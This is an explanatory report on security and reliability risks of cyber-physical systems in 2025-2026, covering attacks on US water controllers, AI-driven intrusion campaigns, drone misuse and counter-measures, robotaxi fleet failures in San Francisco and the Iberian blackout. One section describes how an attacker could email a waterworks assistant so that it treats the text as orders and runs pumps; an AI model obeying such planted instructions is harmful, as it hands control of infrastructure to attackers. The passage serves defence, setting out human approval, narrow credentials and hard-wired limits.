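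Neither test measured how often that would happen. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Even a failed attack could still interrupt a service, because some industrial equipment reacts badly to unexpected traffic.

### The attacks on American water systems

The largest known wave of attacks on plants in 2026 required much less skill than the laboratory scenarios. On 7 April, US agencies warned that Iran-affiliated attackers were exploiting internet-connected controllers, including some made by Rockwell Automation, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

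From 27 July, water utilities in at least seven states reported attacks on two older series of Rockwell controllers, according to FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, which stopped operators from monitoring the equipment and, in some cases, from controlling it. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and said some utilities had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

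The attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water*, 2026). CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, most often through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). The United States has 152,000 public water systems (CBS News, *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*), so if each target belonged to a different water system, the attackers targeted roughly one in 1,500. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, published by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the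 Era of AI.

The FBI and EPA say the intruders turned on password protection as well as setting passwords, which implies that some owners had left it off. CISA told utilities to enable passwords, replace default ones and take their controllers off the internet. It added that even well-run utilities should check for unrecorded modems installed by contractors.

The two alerts from 30 July do not mention AI, and by the end of August nobody had publicly shown that the attackers had used it. Axios discussed the water attacks together with the AI-written programs, but those programs targeted Siemens controllers, while the FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell ones. The same group could still have been behind both the water attacks and the programs. Mueller had medium confidence that one group carried out the water attacks and a reported break-in that shut a British power plant for four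 days without affecting the wider electricity supply.

That group's identity is also uncertain. US spy agencies suspected Iran, but a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran gave no direct evidence of its involvement in Minnesota (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*).

The harm depended on how each utility had set up its equipment. Locking a controller that only monitored a pump did less damage than locking one that ran it. Utilities that could switch to manual operation, as the Ukrainian electricity companies did in 2015, suffered less. The FBI and EPA noticed that some victims had similar networks because outside companies had set them up. An attacker who learns how to get into one customer's system may then get into the others.

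### Faster and cheaper attacks in the autumn

By November there was much stronger evidence that attackers were using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used it, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools built for authorised security tests with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said these tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run.

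They exploited old weaknesses. The NCSC said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacks, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also found the tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later versions might not be.

This is more reassuring about the methods than about the number of victims. A small town's waterworks with a default password was always easy to break into, but it was fairly safe because skilled attackers spent their time on more valuable targets. When searching for targets takes almost no effort, attackers no longer have to choose between them, and being unimportant no longer protects the small ones. Many small utilities also lack the staff and money to improve their defences, according to Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026).

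On 5 December, the FBI reported in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had been running largely automated campaigns against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence, as a presidential order requires. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI did not name victims or culprits. CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, but it did not say how often they occur.

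The technical details in the FBI's warning concern login pages, cloud accounts and web applications, not attacks on controllers. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that AI makes it easier to get into the office networks of organisations that run infrastructure. From there an intruder still has to find a way into the control network, understand the plant and get past its safety devices. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

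### Can AI help defenders more than attackers?

AI that helps attackers find flaws can also help manufacturers find them. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that AI was letting people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

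Over the long run this favours defenders, provided that new versions don't add serious flaws as quickly as repairs remove them. A program contains a limited number of these flaws, and once one is repaired, no attacker can use it. A manufacturer can also search its own code for flaws before it sells the product.

But a repair helps a plant only after someone installs it, and plants can seldom stop for that at short notice. Publishing a repair also tells attackers roughly where the flaw was. Suppose a plant installs updates once every $T$ months and attackers need $a$ months to turn a published repair into a working attack. If repairs appear at random times, the plant is open to attack through each flaw for an average of

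$$\frac{(T-a)^2}{2T} \text{ months}$$

With yearly updates and attackers who need four months, this comes to about 2.7 months. If AI cuts the attackers' four months to a few days, it rises to almost six months. Updating every three months would then reduce it to about 1.5 months, less than the 2.7 months before AI, but the plant would need four planned interruptions a year instead of one.

The calculation does not apply to old controllers that no longer get patches, which attackers routinely target, according to the FBI and EPA. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for patches that would address decades of neglected problems. If AI finds a flaw that old and new controllers share, only owners of the new ones will get the patch, so plants with old controllers may be at greater risk.

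AI can also monitor a network and respond to attacks. Booz Allen says its system, which lures an AI attacker towards decoys and then contains it, cut the attacker's coverage of a network by more than 95 percent in controlled tests. Booz Allen sells the system, and a 95 percent cut in coverage does not necessarily mean 95 percent less damage.

The FBI recommends automating the first response to fast attacks, including isolating affected machines, and having people review the action afterwards. This is usually sensible in an office. A program that checks 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000 will isolate an uncompromised machine about every ten days. An employee can do other work if a laptop is offline for an hour, but a pump may stop if it loses its controller. An attacker could also trigger the response on purpose, as with checks on sensor readings.

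An attacker loses little when an automated attempt fails, but a defender's mistake can stop the plant. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Plants can still become safer without relying on AI. Taking a controller off the internet stops both people and AI agents from reaching it directly. Some controllers also have a physical key switch that can block changes to their program, and the FBI and EPA advise owners to keep it set to block them.

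### AI agents that operators install themselves

Operators also add AI to their own plants, and an agent with permission to act can give an attacker a new way in. Suppose the town installs an assistant that reads maintenance emails and supplier notices and can adjust the pumping schedule. An attacker without the controller's password can still email the town. If the assistant treats text in that email as an order, the attacker gains both access and control, much as a note on a table redirected the robot planners that Samarakoon and colleagues tested. The assistant would also supply the knowledge of which pump to run.

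The FBI warns of this danger in all kinds of organisations. It advises owners to build systems that cannot change settings without a person's approval if they read untrusted outside information. It also warns that attackers take over the accounts that software uses to log in, and recommends short-lived credentials that permit only a specific task. For example, an agent that forecasts demand can use an account that is able to read the water level but not start the pump.

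In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. They advised owners to consider first whether a job needs AI, to keep people responsible for decisions, to plan for what the plant will do when the AI fails, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance covers ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, since an assistant that misreads a genuine email can also run the wrong pump.

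If an agent only gives advice, an owner can go further and use a one-way gateway, which lets data leave the control network but lets nothing in. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend such gateways where they suit the transfer of plant records. The agent can then study the readings and suggest a schedule, which an operator enters by hand. But the agent cannot respond by itself when demand changes overnight.

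If the town wants the agent to act at night, separate equipment can limit what it does. For example, the agent might be free to choose any water level between 2 and 4.5 metres. A hard-wired switch that the agent cannot reprogram would stop the pump at 4.5 metres, and an independent control would start it at 2. An attacker who took over the agent could waste electricity or run the tank down, but could not make the tank overflow while the switch worked. At 2 metres the tank would still hold 200 cubic metres of water, enough for more than three hours of daytime demand.

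## Drones used deliberately to spy, disrupt or injure

A person can do harm with their own cyber-physical system without breaking into someone else's. When a drone carries drugs over a prison wall, the machine is working as designed and the threat is its owner. The passwords and software patches that protect a waterworks from intruders do not stop people from misusing drones they own.

### What autonomy changes for a malicious owner

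Flying a model helicopter used to take a lot of practice, because the pilot had to correct for every gust by hand. On a modern drone, a controller makes those corrections hundreds of times a second, and the pilot only chooses where to go. This is the same simple kind of autonomy as a steam governor's.

If a drone can follow a route by itself, its owner can be far away when it arrives. One person can run several such drones at once, whereas flying one by hand takes a pilot's full attention. A drone that needs no instructions on the way can also fly without a radio link, which police often use to detect a drone, find its pilot or force it down.

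An owner who gives up the link can no longer see what the drone sees or call it back. Autonomy is also not the only way to defeat jamming. Armed groups in Colombia are turning to drones that a person flies all the way through a fibre-optic cable, according to *Colombia Drone Warfare* by the consultancy Grey Dynamics. Drone attacks have probably increased recently more because drones are cheap and easy to use than because they can find their own targets.

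### The sightings that closed airports

On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for four hours after people reported drones overhead. Airlines cancelled at least 109 flights and diverted 51 (Paternoster and Schumann, *Fact-checking Europe's 'drone problem'*, 2025). Police said the next day that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, apparently to show off (Associated Press, *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours*, 2025).

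Nine months later, the police closed the case. *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026) reports that they found no proof that the objects were drones but could not rule it out. Norwegian police ended an investigation at Oslo Airport the same way. The Danish armed forces, however, concluded from soldiers' reports and technical data that drones had flown over military installations several times that month.

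Luxembourg went through the same sequence a year later. Its airport closed temporarily on two evenings in September 2026, and 19 flights were diverted. The government first said that the drones were too large to be ordinary commercial models, according to woxx's *Drones non-identifiés* (2026). On 23 November, the prime minister said he could not confirm that they had been drones (Paperjam's *Le gouvernement ne peut pas confirmer la présence de drones au Findel*). *Alerte aux drones* (Marques, 2026) reports that the state's analysis could neither confirm nor refute that drones had been present.

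The size of a flying object is hard to judge by eye because apparent size depends on distance. A half-metre drone 200 metres away looks as big as a 15-metre helicopter 6 kilometres away, and at night an observer may see only lights. According to sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026), the Belgian television programme Pano found that the defence minister had shared a video of a police helicopter as footage of a drone over Brussels Airport.

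The Dutch newspaper Trouw checked about 60 drone sightings in 11 European countries between August and November 2025, and The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) reports the results.

| What Trouw found | Sightings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Russian drones | 4 |
| Hobby or tourist drones | 3 |
| Something else, such as an aircraft, a ship or a star | 11 |
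| No evidence either way | 40 |

Only seven sightings were therefore confirmed drones, and the four Russian ones were in Poland, Romania and Moldova, close to the war in Ukraine. Of the other 14 sightings that Trouw could explain, 11 were not drones. Drones may make up a larger share of the 40 unexplained sightings, because illegal drones, unlike helicopters, leave no flight record for investigators to look up.

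The official counts also don't show how many drones there were. Belgium's air traffic control company, skeyes, received 46 reports of unauthorised drones in 2025, up from 8 in 2024. The November wave accounted for 24 of them, and the numbers were back to normal by December. Belgian prosecutors opened 29 files on about 40 incidents but reached no conclusion about their origin. They also find it hard to tell local rule-breakers from foreign agents (The Brussels Times' *Federal prosecutor investigates 17 drone incidents*). The defence ministry still calls Russian involvement the most plausible hypothesis.

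Paternoster and Schumann found that disruptions at more than 24 European airports had quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025. Drone incidents recorded in Germany and Denmark rose much less over roughly the same period, so airports had apparently become much quicker to close. German air traffic control recorded a 36 percent rise in drone disturbances, from 141 to 192, and Danish controllers recorded a 16 percent rise in illegal flights, from 92 to 107.

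Closing an airport can be reasonable even if most drone reports are wrong. Suppose a closure costs €2 million and a collision would cost €1 billion. Closing is then worthwhile if the chance of a collision is above 1 in 500. The chance would be 1 in 500 if one report in 50 were a real drone and one real drone in ten would hit an aircraft. But the same reasoning makes flights easy to disrupt, because someone who wants to stop them only has to make the airport unsure whether a drone is there.

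How much a drone sighting disrupts an airport depends heavily on how long the airport remains unsure whether a drone is nearby. Washington's Reagan airport stopped flights for about 20 minutes in September 2026 after two pilots saw a drone over the runway (Cooper, 2026, *Flights briefly paused at DC airport as unauthorized drone appears over runway*). A sighting at Cologne Bonn stopped flights for about two and a half hours (Airways, *Drone Sighting Halts Flights at Cologne Bonn Airport*).

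### Smuggling, spying and armed attacks

The evidence from prisons is firmer, because staff sometimes find the drone or its parcel. The prison service of England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43 percent more than the year before, though the count includes mere sightings. *H1 2026 Drone Incident Trends* (Dzikansky, 2026) lists organised prison smuggling among the patterns that recurred in several parts of the world in early 2026. Dzikansky's employer sells counter-drone equipment.

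Proven cases of spying are rarer. US prosecutors charged a Maryland man with flying a drone over military sites after videos of them appeared on YouTube, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The charge was a misdemeanour for entering closed airspace, which is easier to prove than an intention to help an enemy.

The worst civilian record is in Latin America. NCITE, a US research centre on terrorism, counted 221 incidents with weaponised drones in Mexico between 2021 and 2025 that it attributed to cartels and other criminals. Of these, 27 were fatal, killing 77 people in total (Small Wars Journal (2026)). In Colombia, The Intercept (2026) reports that attacks rose from one in 2023 to at least 107 in 2025. They also spread to more places. ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflict, found drone attacks in 12 Colombian municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Most targeted police,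 soldiers and rival groups, though attacks affecting civilians also rose sharply.

ACLED has counted about 670 armed-drone events across the region since 2018, more than 72 percent of them between January 2025 and August 2026 (CNN).

In the United States, the known attempts on infrastructure failed. A drone modified to damage Pennsylvania's power grid crashed before it reached a substation. Federal agencies called it the first known case of its kind in the country (AVweb's *First Domestic Drone Attack Documented*). The FBI stopped a drone attack on a Nashville substation, and a Tennessee man pleaded guilty to planning it (U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty*). In June 2026, prosecutors charged five men over a plot against an event at the White House. They had guns and a marked map but no explosive drone ready to fly, according to DroneXL (2026).

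These few cases suggest that drones are easy to buy but harder to turn into working weapons. They are weaker evidence about groups with money and practice. Armies routinely attack power stations and refineries with drones, and some of the Latin American groups have now had years to learn.

### Drones that protect people

In 2016, Van Woensel and McCormack expected machines to help relief workers at dangerous sites, and drones now do this. In 2024, the owner of the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant flew small drones into a reactor's containment vessel, where radiation keeps people out. The benefit is clear even without statistics, because the alternatives were to send a person in or leave the vessel uninspected.

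Search and rescue is harder to assess. DJI, the largest drone maker, has counted more than 1,000 people rescued with the help of drones. The tally has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people a search on foot would have found, or how much later.

A Swedish study by Schierbeck and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, compared drones with ambulances for delivering defibrillators, which restart a heart with an electric shock. Drones delivered a defibrillator before the ambulance arrived in 37 of 55 suspected cardiac arrests, with a median lead of 3 minutes 14 seconds. Only 18 of the 37 turned out to be cardiac arrests. Bystanders attached the device in six of those and gave a shock in two, and one of those two patients was alive 30 days later. A single survivor is too few to estimate how many lives the service would save.

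Firefighters use drones with heat cameras to find hot spots through smoke. But during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a hobby drone whose owner only wanted to see the fire hit a water-dropping aircraft and put it out of service for several days.

### Police drones and privacy

Since 2018, police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls, often ahead of a patrol car. In the programme's early years, the police said the drone's view made a patrol car unnecessary in about a quarter of responses. That figure measures saved police time more directly than safety. The police also describe a call about a man with a gun in which the camera showed a cigarette lighter. Officers who know this before they arrive are less likely to shoot someone by mistake.

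The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, objects that such flights could make aerial surveillance routine. A drone on its way to one address passes over hundreds of people who are not suspected of anything, and police can keep the footage and search it later for other purposes. The fear has some basis, as a programme in Baltimore used aircraft to record people's movements across most of the city before a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2021.

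Chula Vista's police reply that they send drones to particular calls and do not patrol with them, and that the camera points at the horizon until the drone arrives. They also publish their flight records. WIRED reporters analysed these records in 2024 and found that about one flight in ten had no stated purpose. The police's reply answers the objection well only for flights that follow the policy, and without the published records nobody outside the department could have checked whether they do.

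### Why counter-measures work less well over a town

Ordinary radar often misses small drones, so defenders add cameras, microphones and antennas that pick up a drone's radio signals. These work less well in towns, where buildings block the view, traffic drowns out the rotors, and phones and routers emit radio signals of their own. Belgium's defence ministry paid €10.4 million for 84 radio antennas. The Brussels Times' *Francken under fire as investigation condemns his €50m anti-drone plan* (2026) reports that the television programme Pano questioned the choice because hostile drones may use satellite, 5G or fibre-optic links instead. The ministry disputes Pano's claim that it overpaid and says auditors checked the price.

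Identification rules require most drones to broadcast their identity and position, so police can quickly rule out lawful flights. A smuggler can switch the transmitter off, but over a town police can't infer much from a missing signal, because faulty drones and very light ones exempt from the rules may not broadcast either. Registration rules also let prosecutors bring a charge when they cannot prove a worse intention. In June 2026, they charged a man in Texas over an unregistered drone near a World Cup match (U.S. Department of Justice's *Honduran National Charged with Illegal Drone Operation in Protected Airspace*).

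Jamming blocks a drone's radio link or satellite signal, and the drone may then land, fly home or fall, depending on its fallback state. Over a town, jamming can also cut off nearby Wi-Fi or disturb an aircraft's navigation. *Belgium* (Silk, 2025) reports that Belgian forces tried a jammer without success during sightings at the Kleine Brogel air base. Michel Liégeois, a professor at UCLouvain, counted resistance to jamming among the signs that the drones over Belgium were sophisticated. This is weak evidence, because jamming would also appear to fail if no drone were present.

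Interception means catching the drone in a net, ramming it, shooting it or taking over its controls. A Belgian official told Brussels Signal (2025) that a downed drone has to land somewhere. A 5-kilogram drone falling from 100 metres hits the ground with up to 4,900 joules of energy, more than most rifle bullets carry. Danish police did not open fire at Copenhagen airport because it was full of passengers and planes. The drone expert Wiebe de Jager insists on certainty that a target is hostile before anyone shoots, because shooting would have been a disaster if the object had been a helicopter (The Star's *Explainer-Drone incursions* (2025)).

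### What local authorities could do in 2026

Until recently, only a few US federal agencies could legally disable a drone, since jamming a signal or seizing an aircraft is normally a crime. The SAFER SKIES Act extended that power to state and local police and prisons for purposes that include protecting critical infrastructure. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission let them use equipment from an approved list even if it had not yet passed the usual tests (sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026)).

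Staff must first train at the FBI's centre in Alabama, the only body that can certify them. By July, it had trained people from 46 agencies, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants more training sites. The country has about 18,000 police agencies, so roughly one in 400 could use the new power. In October, 29 governors from both parties also asked for more training (Walsh, 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). A slow start has one advantage, because an untrained officer using a jammer near an airport could do more harm than the drone.

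In Belgium, commanders could bring down a drone directly above a military base, but the law was unclear once the drone had flown beyond the fence. The federal police had a counter-drone unit, but nobody contacted it during one airport shutdown (The Brussels Times' *Belgium has an anti-drone unit, but it was 'not contacted'*). Luxembourg's government has proposed wider powers for its police and army. Other European governments are considering whether to let energy companies disable drones themselves, according to Capital's *Europa se pregătește pentru atacuri cu drone asupra infrastructurii energetice*.

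### "Smart for one", "dumb for all"

The 2016 study for the European Parliament remarked that what is "smart for one" may become "dumb for all" once everyone has the technology. This can happen when each user imposes a cost on the others. Suppose each of $N$ drone owners in a town gains $b$ a year and costs every other owner $c$ in noise, lost privacy and risk. Each then ends up with

$$b - (N-1)\,c$$

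If $b$ is €200 and $c$ is 50 cents, each owner is about €150 better off when there are 100 owners, but about €300 worse off when there are 1,000. Even then, no owner gains by giving up their drone alone, because they would lose €200 and the other 999 drones would still be flying.

The remark applies best to armed groups, because one side's gain is its rival's loss. By 2025, almost all the major groups in Colombia were believed to be using armed drones. The UN's mine action service reports that the Colombian defence ministry is now buying an "Anti-Drone Shield" (UNMAS, 2026). All sides now spend more, and civilians face a new danger. When drones deliver defibrillators, a delivery in one town takes nothing away from a patient in the next, so $c$ is close to zero and wider use helps almost everyone.

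Ordinary drones differ from the model because a few owners cause most of the harm. The United States had more than a million registered drones in December 2024, and most flights are legal, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). INTERPOL's *Innovation : Defending against drones in the air and at sea* says that the benefits of drones "are matched by" their usefulness to criminals, but does not measure either.

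The few people who misuse drones can still bring restrictions on everyone else who flies. After the sightings of September 2025, Denmark closed its airspace to all civil drones (Unmanned Airspace's *Danish police find no proof of drones* (2026)). During the 2026 World Cup, flight restrictions grounded licensed American pilots who already had permission to fly.

Lawful flights also make hostile ones harder to find. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful flights, a town with 100 lawful flights a day gets one false alarm daily, and a town with 10,000 gets 100. Police who get 100 false alarms a day will soon stop responding. If broadcast identities let police clear 99 percent of lawful flights beforehand, the busier town gets only one false alarm a day.

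## Many machines failing at once

A town with 10,000 drone flights a day may have thousands of drone owners, but a few manufacturers will have written most of the drones' software. A flaw in one manufacturer's software could disable many drones at once. The cars in a robotaxi fleet have even more in common, because one company runs them, writes their software and answers their requests for help.

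Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. One driver looking at a phone doesn't make another more likely to misjudge a bend. Cars running the same program, however, tend to respond to the same scene in the same way. If the program handles dark traffic lights badly, a thousand cars may make the same mistake at dark lights across the city. Engineers call the failure of many units for one shared reason a common-cause failure.

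*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applied this reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. If a person has to approve each attack, that person can stop after the first mistake. Without that approval, a flaw shared by every weapon of one type could make many of them fail before anyone intervenes. Scharre says the possible damage from a single machine depends on how hazardous its task is and how long a person takes to correct the failure. For a fleet, it also depends on how many machines fail together.

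People also fail at the same time, but to a lesser degree than programs. Fog can cause many human drivers to crash on the same morning, but some slow down and others stay at home, so they rarely all make the same mistake.

### What a fleet has in common

Shared software can carry a flaw for months before anything triggers it. The school-bus fault was already in every affected Waymo car before the first one passed a stopped bus. An update can also introduce a new flaw everywhere within hours. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines around the world to cancel flights. One wrong map entry can likewise send every car towards the same closed road.

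Other shared causes lie outside the machines. Robotaxis use mobile phone networks to reach remote staff, and electric ones need the power grid to recharge. A flood or a large crowd can put every car in a district in the same difficult situation at once. A single power cut may shut off traffic lights, disrupt phone networks and stop chargers at the same time.

### Why the average hides the danger

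Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 0.001 chance of getting stranded on a given day. On average, one car a day gets stranded. If the cars fail independently, the chance that at least 20 get stranded on the same day is

$$\sum_{k=20}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}\,0.001^k\,0.999^{1000-k} \approx 1.3\times 10^{-19}$$

This is so small that it would practically never happen.

Now suppose a tenth of each car's risk comes from a cause that stops the whole fleet. Each car then has a 0.0009 chance of getting stranded for its own reasons, and there is a 0.0001 chance that all 1,000 stop together. The average is still

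$$1000 \times 0.0009 + 0.0001 \times 1000 = 1 \text{ car a day}$$

About once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, every car in the fleet stops. A company that had run the fleet for ten years would have a 69 percent chance of never having seen this happen.

The average harm also rises, even though the average number of stranded cars doesn't. Suppose tow crews can clear 20 cars an hour. If 1,000 cars get stranded on separate days, each blocks the road for three minutes, for a total of 50 hours. If they all get stranded at once, the last one waits 50 hours, and the total is

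$$\frac{1000 \times 1001}{2 \times 20} \approx 25{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

The same number of failures therefore blocks roads for about 500 times as long. In practice, many cars would start moving again without a tow truck, but any shared queue for help lengthens the blockages in the same way.

Shared causes of failure also make backups less useful. Suppose a reservoir has two backup probes, as Taum Sauk did, and each fails one time in 100. If a tenth of that risk comes from a shared cause, both fail about one time in 925 instead of one time in 10,000.

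On 28 August 2023, a British air traffic control system and its backup failed for the same reason. The main system, which processes flight plans, received one containing two places with the same name, could not interpret it and shut itself down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. Controllers had to limit the number of flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. No hardware broke, and a third copy of the software would probably have failed as well.

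### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable trouble during the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above their usual number. Remote staff fell behind, and some cars remained at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

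Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, which matches the remainder. SFCTA probably counted stops as cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

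The number of stops is an uncertain measure of how much the cars added to the gridlock because, as Waymo points out, it includes cars waiting in ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Still, a few badly placed cars can do serious harm. SFCTA counted at least three that got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, including the one at the substation.

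City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Some robotaxis had also blocked other robotaxis. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, crews may have to free such cars in a particular order. This is difficult if the company's software and remote staff deal with each car separately.

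Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can also mark a region as having lost power. Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights. This should prevent the backlog, but it also removes a human check. If the program misjudges dark intersections, more cars could cross when they should wait.

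### Fireworks and floods

On 4 July 2026, thousands of people tried to leave a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge at once. Dozens of Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock, and crews had to tow several whose batteries had run out, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that clearing the cars took several hours. Some drivers were still stuck after 1:30 a.m., according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*.

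It is hard to tell how much of the delay the robotaxis caused, because the crowd would have caused a bad traffic jam even without them. Uber blamed Waymo in a letter to the city, but Uber's drivers compete with Waymo's cars. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl. A large crowd evidently doesn't always stop the fleet, so how the roads filled up that night probably mattered too.

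The city had coordinated with Waymo beforehand, according to Chang's *Executive Director's Report* (2026). Afterwards, the mayor asked California to make companies prove, before they operate during major events, that they can keep cars from staying stranded in traffic lanes and can adjust operations in real time. The mayor wrote that no major emergency had occurred during the power cut or the fireworks, but that emergency crews would have met the same gridlock if one had.

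A storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had tracked it and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, blocking one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Elsewhere, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over more than ten times, and could not reach Waymo's support staff.

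Waymo paused its robotaxi service in San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay around 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). It had not resumed by 3 p.m. The Machine Record gives the locations of two stuck cars, and Barmann mentions several on Oak Street, but neither gives a total or reports a delayed emergency vehicle. Human drivers got stuck too, and firefighters rescued two people from cars in the floodwater.

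When many autonomous cars use the same fallback in a storm and stop in front of deep water, they can block streets that people and emergency vehicles need. Stopping is still safer for the passengers than driving into the water. In May, Waymo issued a recall because its cars could enter flooded roads.

Five days later, Waymo tried a different remedy and agreed to pause its San Francisco service ahead of more heavy rain and unusually high tides, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) notes that the pause began at 4 a.m. and had no set end. An early pause keeps cars from blocking flooded streets, but it also takes away transport when walking and cycling are hardest. The disruption is modest while people have other ways to travel, but it would grow if robotaxis replaced many of the city's taxis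 and private cars.

Fleet stoppages are also more likely to coincide with emergencies than they would be by chance, because the same power cut or flood can stop the cars and endanger people. A strong earthquake could knock out the traffic lights, damage the phone network and injure thousands of people within a minute. Multiplying the chance of a fleet stoppage by the chance of a major emergency, as if they were independent, would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of both happening together.

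### How a blackout spread through Spain and Portugal

The robotaxis that blocked one another failed in a cascade as well as from a common cause. Power grids show most clearly how a cascade spreads.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026) calls this the most severe blackout on the European grid in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up the official investigation under a panel of 49 experts, led by specialists from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout did not affect.

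Grid operators must keep voltage within limits, because high voltage can damage equipment. Long power lines that carry little power tend to raise the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work.

The voltage had started to vary noticeably at around 10:30 that morning, and the grid later began to oscillate. Operators reduced the oscillations, but their measures lightened the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have enough time.

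ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

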